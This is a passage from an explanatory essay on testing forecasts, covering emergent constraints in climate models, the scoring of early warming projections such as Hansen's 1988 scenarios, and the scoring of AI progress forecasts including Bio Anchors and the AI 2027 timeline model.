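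If a constraint becomes widely accepted, modellers may adjust new models to agree with it, deliberately or not. The next ensemble would then have little spread in x or y, which would look like scientific progress but leave too little variation to test the relation again. The review reports no case of this so far.

### Better evidence for a constraint

The usual advice is to require a stated mechanism and then test the relation on models that were not used to find it. Ideally, a simple physical theory predicts the relation, including its slope, before researchers look at the ensemble. If a search finds the relation first, they should treat it as a hypothesis and look for the mechanism.

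Changing parameters in a single model is a stricter test than a correlation across existing models because it is closer to an experiment. If snow formulas control both x and y, changing them should move the model along the fitted line, while changing an unrelated formula should not affect y. Few centres have the computing time for this test.

Researchers can also try to constrain a narrower quantity than equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). Many processes contribute to ECS, so one observable is unlikely to capture them all. The response of subtropical low clouds to sea surface temperature is more promising because the mechanism is plausible and the relation with ECS held in the CMIP6 models, although satellites have observed these clouds for only a short time. A major 2020 assessment of ECS gave little weight to emergent constraints on ECS itself and relied more on observed warming and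 evidence about individual feedbacks.

Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, propose a larger change, drawn from machine learning. They object that researchers derive an emergent constraint by fitting a line directly to the models' simulated futures, with only about 10 to 60 models as data points. In their alternative, controlling factor analysis, researchers learn the relation from past data alone and use the simulated futures to test it.

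To project changes in clouds, researchers first use each model's simulation of the past to learn how month-to-month changes in clouds depend on patterns of surface temperature and the stability of the air. They check the learned relation on past months that they held back. Then they test whether it predicts the same model's clouds after carbon dioxide quadruples, given the temperature and stability that the model simulates. They repeat this perfect-model experiment across an ensemble of models. Finally, they learn the relation from real observations and apply it to the changes in temperature and stability that the models project.

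In 2021, Ceppi and Nowack applied the method to the global cloud feedback and found a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and simulated feedbacks across models. Comparing predictions with simulations is a far more demanding test than checking how well a line fits the points used to draw it. It also lets researchers measure the method's errors in a simulated changed climate and include them in the final range.

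Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge that the method corrects how clouds respond to temperature and stability but still takes the future changes in those two factors from the models. Like any perfect-model experiment, the test also cannot reveal a process that all the models lack. Nowack helped to develop the method, so other groups' results with it will be more informative than its advocates' arguments.

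In 2026, climate scientists still disagree about how far to trust constraints based on short-term fluctuations. ClimateBench v2, by Watson-Parris and colleagues, describes a trade-off. Seasonal cycles and yearly fluctuations provide a clear signal, but their link to long-term change may not hold from one generation of models to the next. Long-term trends are more directly related to future warming, but internal variability and uncertain forcing obscure them.

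The benchmark compares each model directly with the warming since 2015 instead of fitting a line across models. Only later observations can show whether the models that do well will also be more accurate in 2050. Such observations have begun to show how accurate decades-old projections were.

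## Scoring early warming projections against what happened

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and enough years have passed to compare the older ones with the warming that followed. The most systematic comparison is a 2020 study by Hausfather and colleagues. Nobody in 1970 could tune a model to the temperatures of the 1990s, so this test avoids the main weakness of hindcasts.

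### Seventeen projections and two measures

The team searched the literature up to the early 1990s for papers that gave global temperatures for at least two dates and the carbon dioxide levels those temperatures were based on. Eleven papers qualified, containing 14 projections. From the mid-1990s most modelling was tied to the IPCC's assessments, so the team added the main projections from the first three assessments, the last of which appeared in 2001. They analysed the IPCC's 2007 projection separately because ten years of observations were too few to judge it by. The selection criteria did not depend on how accurate a projection proved, so the 17 projections include failures.

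The team scored each projection from its publication to the end of 2017, when their estimates of the actual forcing stopped, or to the projection's own final year if that came sooner. One measure was the trend in temperature over time, which they compared with five observational records. It tests the model and the assumed emissions together. To test the model's response alone, they rearranged the proportionality rule and calculated an implied TCR:

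implied TCR = 3.7 W/m² × change in temperature ÷ change in human forcing

If a modeller assumed 20% too much forcing and the model warmed 20% too much as a result, the implied TCR would still be correct. The formula leaves out volcanic and solar forcing because the rule does not hold for sudden jumps in forcing. For the real climate, the team combined the five temperature records with 1,000 possible histories of human forcing.

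"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed values included zero. For temperature change over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little. For implied transient climate response (TCR), which relates warming to the change in radiative forcing, 14 were consistent.

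They also calculated a skill score against a forecast of no change. For straight trends it amounts to:

skill = 1 − size of the error in the trend ÷ observed trend

A projection that was 30% too high or too low scores 0.7. In the table, a dagger marks a projection that was inconsistent with observations on that measure.

| Projection | Years scored | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
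| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41† |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19† | 0.42† |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67† | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76† | 0.82 |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
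| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77† | 0.87 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38† | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48† | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66† | 0.28† |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| *IPCC 2007 (separate)* | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

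The average score was 0.69 on both measures, which corresponds to a typical error of about 31%.

A projection can be consistent with observations without being accurate. Hansen's 1981 scenario 2a failed the consistency test on temperature with an error of about 23%, while the IPCC's 1990 projection passed with an error of about 37%. The IPCC's projection was scored against nine fewer years of observations, so the uncertainty was wider and a larger error could still be due to chance.

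The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in its 2021 assessment, repeats the comparison for a selection of these projections. It extends the temperatures to 2020 but the forcing only to 2017.

### Hansen's three scenarios

James Hansen's 1988 projections attracted the most public attention because he presented them to the US Congress. He ran one model with three forcing scenarios. Scenario A was a high extreme, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts in emissions, and Hansen's team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

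Scenario B warmed about 54% faster than the real climate did from 1988 to 2017. The formula gives a skill of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, close to the reported 0.48, which is a median over many versions of the observations. But the forcing in Scenario B also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing. Dividing one excess by the other isolates the model's response:

1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, which gives the reported skill of 0.79. The excess forcing explains roughly half of the overshoot. Most of the excess forcing came from methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that governments began to phase out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol because they destroy ozone.

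The other scenarios show where this correction breaks down. In Scenario A, forcing grew 97% too fast, and the score of 0.38 implies an overshoot of about 62%. The same division gives 1.62 ÷ 1.97 = 0.82, so the model appears to respond 18% too weakly, although it responded 21% too strongly in Scenario B. The results differ because the model's ocean delays warming, and the surface falls further behind when forcing rises quickly.

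In Scenario C, forcing is roughly constant after 2000, but the simulated surface keeps warming because the ocean is still adjusting to earlier forcing. Warming without extra forcing inflates the implied TCR, and the score drops from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction for forcing. This correction is reliable only when the assumed forcing grew at about the real pace. In most of the projections, it grew no more than 1.3 times as fast as actual forcing, and Scenario B is just inside that limit.

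Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, announced its results in a 2019 blog post, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* In the comments, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that they confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He had argued in 2008 that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but that the temperature forecast had still overshot. The 21% error is the right figure for judging the model's physics, but the 54% error is the one that would have mattered to someone who used Scenario B in 1988 to plan for the temperature of 2017.

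### Right temperatures from cancelling errors

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection has the second-highest temperature score in the table, 0.91, but one of the lowest scores for implied TCR, 0.41. His model warmed about 1.6 times too much for each unit of forcing. Since its warming trend was within about 9% of the observed trend, its forcing must have grown at only 57 to 69% of the real rate.

Hausfather and colleagues trace both errors to simplifications that several models of the 1970s shared. The modellers assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once, with no delay while the ocean takes up heat, so their models reached the full equilibrium warming immediately. With the IPCC's present best estimates of 3°C for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) and 1.8°C for TCR, omitting the delay would by itself multiply the warming by about 1.7. The modellers also included only the forcing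 from carbon dioxide, leaving out methane and the other greenhouse gases. The projections by Manabe, Mitchell, Benson and Broecker got the temperature nearly right because the excessive response offset the missing forcing.

In many of these projections, the modellers also expected carbon dioxide to rise faster than it did. Among those from the 1970s, only Mitchell's had its growth about right. His model's temperature projection would have been much worse with the correct total forcing. Its errors offset each other, as errors in sensitivity and aerosols did in later hindcasts, and nobody in 1970 could have known that they would cancel so well for thirty years.

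John Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both measures, so its accuracy did not depend on this cancellation, although Gavin Schmidt considers it somewhat lucky.

Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider projected far too little warming in 1971. According to Schmidt, they had left out the adjustment of the stratosphere and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider found the faults in 1975 by checking the physics, long before the temperature record could have shown them. In 1981 he and Starley Thompson published a new projection, which scored 0.76 on temperature and 0.82 on implied TCR.

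### How hard the test was to pass

A forecast of no change is easy to beat when the planet is warming, because any projected trend between zero and twice the observed one earns a positive score. This weakness matters less for the projections of the early 1970s, since scientists then believed that the world had been cooling for a few decades. Someone extending that trend would have forecast no warming, so the modellers had to use physics to predict a change of direction.

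By the 1990s the warming was visible, so a fairer baseline than no change would be continued warming at the same rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planet had been warming by 0.18°C per decade and then warmed by 0.20°C per decade. A model that projected 0.24°C would score 0.80 against a baseline of no change. Extending the old trend would score 0.90, without any climate model. Against that trend, the model's skill is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = −1. The later scores in the table are therefore weaker evidence of skill than the early ones. The choice of baseline matters just as much in scoring forecasts of AI progress.

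The team corrected the forcing after the event by applying one formula to all 17 projections. This lowered eight scores, raised eight and left one unchanged, so the correction did not simply rescue failed projections. It lowered the scores of projections whose errors had cancelled out and raised the scores of those with sound physics but poor guesses about emissions, as a useful correction should.

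Uncertainty about the real forcing, mainly from aerosols, makes the test of implied transient climate response (TCR) more lenient. Manabe's 1970 projection scored only 0.51, but it still counted as consistent because its range ran from −0.11 to 0.94. Such wide ranges may explain part of the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections.

A typical error of 31% is also too large to narrow estimates of the climate's response. If the true TCR were 1.8°C, errors of that size would give estimates from 1.2 to 2.4°C, a wider range than the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. The old projections are good evidence that greenhouse gases cause roughly as much warming as physicists calculated, but they are little help in choosing between today's models.

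In a comment under Schmidt's post, George Tselioudis argued that greenhouse forcing has dominated natural variability so thoroughly over the past fifty years that even models with no real ocean circulation and rudimentary clouds captured the warming trend. The prediction of global warming is more secure because it does not depend on getting those details right. For the same reason, a modern model's success in predicting the trend cannot show that it simulates ocean circulation and clouds correctly.

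### How many years a score needs

The 17 projections had between 16 and 40 years of observations behind their scores. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the difference one wants to detect. If temperatures vary around a straight trend by s degrees from year to year, and α is the correlation between one year and the next, the years needed to detect a difference of d degrees per year are roughly:

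years = cube root of [48 × s² × (1 + α) ÷ ((1 − α) × d²)]

This is the point where the difference is twice the uncertainty in the observed trend. With plausible values of 0.1°C for s and 0.5 for α, it takes about 15 years to distinguish warming of 0.2°C per decade from no warming. Distinguishing 0.25 from 0.20°C per decade takes about 39 years.

RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, last updated in January 2026, gives trends since 1984 for Hansen's three scenarios and an observed trend of 0.23°C per decade. Putting them into the formula gives:

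| Scenario | Trend per decade | Years to distinguish from no warming | Years to distinguish from the observed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35°C | 11 | 22 |
| B | 0.29°C | 12 | 34 |
| C | 0.15°C | 19 | 28 |

By about 2000, observers could have told whether the planet was warming, as Scenario B projected. They could not have been confident until around 2020 that the projected warming was too fast, although they could have detected a larger error sooner.

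These estimates are rough and sometimes too cautious. Hausfather and colleagues detected the 23% error in Hansen's 1981 scenario 2a after 36 years, although the formula gives about 40. But the estimates match the general pattern that the range of possible scores narrows with more years of data. The temperature score of the IPCC's 2001 projection was between 0.15 and 0.98 after 16 years, while that of Hansen's 1981 scenario 1 was between 0.81 and 0.99 after 36 years.

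The wait also means that scientists no longer use the models with the longest records. Projections from a 2020 model cannot be checked against 15 years of observations until 2035, and by then modelling centres will have replaced the model. The physics they share is most of what carries over from Hansen's model to its successors.

### The record since 2017

Two exceptionally warm years, 2023 and 2024, brought observations closer to Scenario B. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) note in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* that the planet was 1.47°C warmer in 2024 than in 1850–1900, breaking the record set in 2023. In RealClimate's figures, Scenario B's trend is 26% above the observed one. This is not a direct update of the 54%, because the trend starts in 1984 instead of 1988 and also ends later.

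Zeke Hausfather compared newer models with observations up to October 2025, in an article that Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025). The CMIP3 models, run around 2004, match the observed warming trend since 1970 almost exactly. The CMIP5 average warms about 10% too fast over the same period, and the CMIP6 average 23 to 25% too fast. Without its most sensitive models, CMIP6 does about as well as CMIP5.

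Much of that agreement is hindcast, however, because the CMIP3 runs use observed forcings up to 2000. Only the years since then count as a projection, and in those years the climate warmed faster than the models did. Observed warming is above the range containing 90% of the CMIP3 simulations for trends that begin between 2002 and 2004, depending on the temperature record. It has also been above the CMIP5 range over the past 18 years. The full CMIP6 average shows too much warming since 1970 but comes closest to the warming of the past two decades.

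Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell whether the hot models were right after all. The planet warmed by about 0.4°C per decade from 2011 to 2025, but 2011 had a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and 2024 had a moderately strong El Niño. Years near the ends of a short record have a large effect on its trend. Making the last of 15 years 0.2°C warmer raises the trend by 0.05°C per decade, and making the first year 0.2°C colder adds the same amount. Over 30 years, each change would add only about 0.013°C per decade. Hausfather puts the human-caused rate at 0.27 to 0.3°C per decade, which would fit the screened CMIP6 models better than the full set.

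He thinks trends can reasonably be compared only over 15 years or more, but even a 15-year comparison can mislead. From 1998 to 2012, warming seemed to slow, and the CMIP5 models looked too hot. Part of the apparent slowdown came from buoys replacing ships in measuring sea surface temperature, and internal variability also played an important role. The slowdown largely vanished in the following years. The gap between CMIP5 and observations is now larger than it was in 2012, but the models are now cooler than observations.

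### Trends that the models miss

Hausfather and colleagues scored only the global average temperature, the most commonly available output from early models. A model can get that average right while placing the warming in the wrong regions. Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well newer models, given the historical forcings, reproduce 27 features of the changing climate. They rated 10 as successes, including the rise in global temperature, the warming of the Arctic and the increase in water vapour. In seven cases, most models had the direction of change right but not its size. Six were clear failures, and four were too uncertain to judge. The reviewers chose the features from published research rather than at random, so these counts do not give a success rate.

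The most prominent failure is in the tropical Pacific. In most simulations, the east warms more than the west, so the temperature difference between them shrinks, but in the real ocean that difference has grown over recent decades. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as large as the average of the observational estimates, and only 20 reached the lowest of those estimates. Internal variability is strong in this region, but it could explain the mismatch by itself only if the real climate were a 1-in-500 case, or 1-in-25 if the lowest estimate is correct.

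This failure also affects how to interpret the models' success with global temperature. Models with more warming in the eastern Pacific tend to warm more globally. The eastern Pacific has warmed little, yet the planet has warmed more than that relation would suggest. Some models may therefore get the global average about right by combining too much warming in the Pacific with too little elsewhere, which would be a modern case of cancelling errors. Simpson and colleagues describe another case in the Arctic, where the only CMIP5 simulations that lost sea ice as fast as observed were those that warmed too much globally.

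Several other failures matter to people planning for a warmer climate. The models simulate a rise in moisture in the air near the ground in dry regions, as physicists would expect with warming, but observers have found no rise on average. Summers in western and central Europe have warmed and dried more than the models simulate. According to Shaw (2026), heat waves in western Europe increased 3.5 to 4 times as much as the global mean from 1979 to 2020, which the models do not capture.

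Models can also misjudge how soon a change becomes distinguishable from natural variability. *Widespread persistent changes to temperature extremes occurred earlier than predicted* (2018) compares CMIP5 simulations with land observations. A lasting fall in the number of cold nights had emerged over 67% of the land with data, compared with an average of 30% in the simulations. For warm nights, the shares were 55% in the observations and 28% in the simulations. The simulations were much closer to the observations for warm days, at 18% compared with 16%.

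A mismatch does not always mean the model is wrong. Earlier researchers had reported that extreme winter cold was becoming more common in the northern hemisphere, contrary to the models. Simpson and colleagues explain that the apparent increase came from changes in which places had data. Once researchers allowed for this, both observations and models showed a decline. The CMIP5 models failed to reproduce a weakening of summer storms, but the CMIP6 models do reproduce it, possibly because modellers gave them better estimates of aerosols. Some present failures may also disappear as researchers correct the data or the model inputs.

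Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens argued in *Nature* in 2025 that other failures may point to missing physics. *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's summary of their article, describes how small and medium-sized disturbances in the tropics can change large-scale winds through mechanisms that current models, with their parameterisations, lack. Shaw and Kang (2026) report that models correctly predicted that land would warm more than the ocean and the Arctic most of all, but that discrepancies are accumulating, especially at regional scales.

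Shaw and Stevens do not think the regional failures weaken the case for cutting emissions, because the prediction of global warming rests on basic physics and has already come true. The failures are a greater problem for adaptation. A city deciding how to prepare for heat, or a farmer choosing what to plant, needs a local forecast, and the good scores for global temperature are little guide to its accuracy.

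## Hindcasting and scoring forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress have much shorter track records than warming projections, but a few are now old enough to score. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020. She gave a median date in the 2050s for when developers would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and most forecasters now discuss dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

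### A distance divided by a speed

Cotra counted computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Her calculation had four steps:

- She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain. Another used all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP.
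- She forecast how fast developers' computing power would grow, from their spending and the falling price of chips.
- She forecast how fast better algorithms would make each FLOP more useful.
- She worked out when the combined growth would reach the requirement.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a new algorithm halves the FLOP needed to reach some level of ability, the same computing power provides twice as much effective compute.

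When effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the waiting time is:

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Astral Codex Ten puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, reportedly expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, measured growth of 10.7 times a year. The expected rate covers 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, so covering all twelve would take about 22 years (12 ÷ 0.556). At the measured rate, it would take about 12 years.

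The comparison comes from a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Crox's own figures are further apart:

| Growth rates from | Expected growth per year | Years to cross | Measured growth per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6× | 22 | 10.7× | 12 |
| Crox | 2.5× | 30 | 12× | 11 |

The 2.5 is probably the safer figure for what Davidson's model assumed, because Crox derived it from the model's settings. The 3.6 is also Astral Codex Ten's figure for the measured growth of physical computing power alone, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. Neither row reproduces the published dates exactly, because growth in the full models is not constant. In Davidson's model, training can use only a limited share of the world's chips, and after 2029 growth in physical computing power drops to about 25% a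 year.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch measured a threefold improvement. Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress towards AGI because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. Later research showed that the measured speed varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was easy.

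Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Even so, the model gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's median forecast. A few years before Crox's report card, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified one reason. The model used single values for very uncertain growth rates, which made its range of dates too narrow.

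### Checking the inputs without the outcome

Astral Codex Ten says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Epoch's numbers replace the old ones. In Crox's text, the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 by also cutting the effective compute required for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

He based the cut on what AI could already do. Davidson had assumed that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10% of AI research tasks, with 2.5% as his central estimate. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP and added the remaining 5.3 orders of magnitude. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and the average over his scenarios, some with slower growth, is 2030. He calls the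 first change uncontroversial and the second "more debatable".

Here the report card differs from the scoring of old warming projections. Hausfather and colleagues could remove the error in assumed forcing because they had observed warming to compare with the model's. In Cotra's model, effective compute corresponds to forcing, and the response is how much ability a given amount of it produces. Epoch's data show that she got the growth of effective compute wrong, but not whether 10³² or 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for AGI, because nobody has trained an AGI.

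Crox's second change does concern the response, but he admits that his estimate of 1 to 10% is hard to support with data. Astral Codex Ten's view that Cotra's anchors look about right rests partly on a subjective sense of how far AI has left to go. The report card is better evidence for Cotra's broader claim that progress would come largely from more computing power and that researchers could measure it. That claim has held up for six years, although critics expected a change of method to make her calculation irrelevant.

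Even the input is harder to measure than carbon dioxide in the air. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that algorithmic progress was 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the standard estimate is threefold. The higher figures include improvements made after a model's initial training, and they measure how much less compute later developers need to reach an ability that someone has already achieved. They may therefore overstate progress at the frontier. But if 16-fold were right for Cotra's model, effective compute would grow 58-fold a year and cross the twelve orders of magnitude in less than seven years.

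### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by extending a trend in what AI systems can do. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The group supported the timing with a quantitative model. The most detailed outside examination of the model was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, in which titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked through the written method and the code.

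The simpler of the model's two methods uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The modellers started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling every 4.5 months. They then asked when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months of work, and Eli Lifland at ten years.

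Each of them gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times on that curve form a series with a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon doubles infinitely many times within those 45 months. For an initial doubling time T₀ and a reduction α, the limit is always T₀ ÷ α. With the modellers' values, and t in months, the curve is:

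horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the formula gives no meaningful answer. The starting horizon only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Start and target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
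|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the superexponential curve reaches it only eight months later. Starting the curve from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, at which a system can do nothing useful, delays the result by only 16 months. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with that starting value, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

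titotal accepts that a formula can be a good approximation over a short range even if it eventually breaks down, and the modellers switch to another method once the horizon passes a threshold. But they still need a reason to think that doublings shorten in this way before then. Their main argument was that going from one-week to one-year tasks may be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. titotal suspects the opposite, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks, but neither side had a measurement that could settle the question.

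The modellers conceded some points. Lifland agreed to drop an argument based on companies releasing models sooner after training, which, if anything, implied slower growth. In a revised model he also treated the 10% as uncertain, and his median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2030. The group's broader defence was that it preferred its second method, which adds separate estimates for several further obstacles, but that method contains the same time horizon calculation. The method starts from the date when AI systems match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up describes estimating this date from a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the code uses dates the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their choice.

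### Running the research speed-up backwards

The AI 2027 model also assumes that AI tools speed up the research that improves AI. The modellers set the present speed-up of algorithmic research at a factor of about 1.1, and a formula raises it as AI approaches the superhuman coder. In one of the few real hindcasts of an AI forecasting model, titotal ran the formula backwards from 2025. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster.

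The mismatch arises because the formula lets the factor fall below 1 going back in time, which would mean that AI tools slowed research down before they existed. titotal calculated that the modellers would have to assume a final speed-up of only 1.17 to get a factor of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. That would remove nearly all the acceleration from the forecast.

The hindcast seems fair, even though the modellers designed the formula for the years ahead and never claimed that it described the past. titotal argues that nothing in the formula makes 2025 special, so someone starting the simulation in 2022 should have found the same relative speeds. Much of the forecast depends on how the speed-up grows, and that can only be checked against the past.

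The hindcast has a different weakness, which is that titotal compared its result with a forecaster's opinion, not with a measurement. The comparison shows that the formula and the opinion cannot both be right, but not which is wrong. The limited measurements available make the formula look worse. A randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

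Growth in AI capabilities is only indirect evidence of a research speed-up. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) notes that researchers must first estimate how much of the growth came from human research and training compute. It also calls such growth "intrinsically a lagging metric", because it can be seen only after a model has gained the new abilities. Climate scientists separate causes by running a model without human forcings, but AI researchers have no comparably tested model that they could run without the AI tools.

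### One record and several futures

METR's record had only 11 data points when titotal wrote, so very different curves could fit it. He fitted two, each with three adjustable numbers, and found a negligible difference in how well they matched. By 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six futures, endorsing none, each with some argument behind it:

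| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the average pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
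| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two already look too fast, or their thresholds were too low. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project still placed the automation of coding in the future.

More data have not removed the ambiguity. In METR's January 2026 version of the series, the time horizon doubles about every 200 days if the fit starts in 2019 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Starting from five hours at the beginning of 2026, the horizon would reach a year of work after 8.6 doublings, in autumn 2030 at the slower rate or early 2028 at the faster one. The faster rate may continue, or it may reflect a one-off gain from training AI systems to work as agents, a possibility METR raised when it first published the trend.

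A simple hindcast gives some support to those who expected acceleration. Someone at the start of 2024 who assumed a doubling time of 200 days would have forecast a 13-fold increase over two years. With a doubling time of 89 days, the increase is nearly 300-fold. The test favors the steady trend, because the 200-day figure already includes the recent growth. The result counts against the steady trend but doesn't show which curve should replace it, since several of titotal's curves accelerate and their forecasts differ by years.

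### Grading AI 2027 after its first year

AI 2027 contains many dated predictions, and its authors have graded the first of them. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, with a score of 1 meaning that it kept pace. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. To get this figure, they averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

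They then used the result to adjust the scenario, in which a rapid takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. A score below 1 does not refute what they believed, since 2027 was earlier than any of their median dates.

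The individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That prediction missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5, so the skill score used for warming projections is 1 − 10.5 ÷ 2.5 = −3.2. Revenue grew very fast, so a forecast of no change would have done badly there. A pace multiplier does not show this difference between the two forecasts, because it has no baseline.

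The time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published. That curve contained an error, and titotal had earlier shown that it did not come from the model. Hausfather and colleagues avoided this problem because they took each old projection from a published paper. A forecaster who wants a fair score later needs to archive the exact curve and the code that produced it.

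The better score is also weak evidence on whether growth is superexponential. Over the eight months from April to December 2025, the horizon doubles 1.86 times on the basic superexponential curve and 1.78 times with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. The resulting horizons differ by 6%, far too little to detect. By April 2027 they would differ by a factor of 3.7, enough to tell the two apart if METR could still measure horizons that long. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the measurement to get harder as AI systems improve.

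The AI Futures Project's prediction for AI's speed-up of AI research scored especially badly because the project lowered its estimate of the early 2025 speed-up after METR's trial. Its estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as its original estimate for the start. In a later reply to a reader, one of the project's authors suggested that this made the grade arguably too harsh. The rate of improvement may have been closer to the forecast than the level was, much as Hansen's model responded more accurately to forcing than its temperature forecast suggested.

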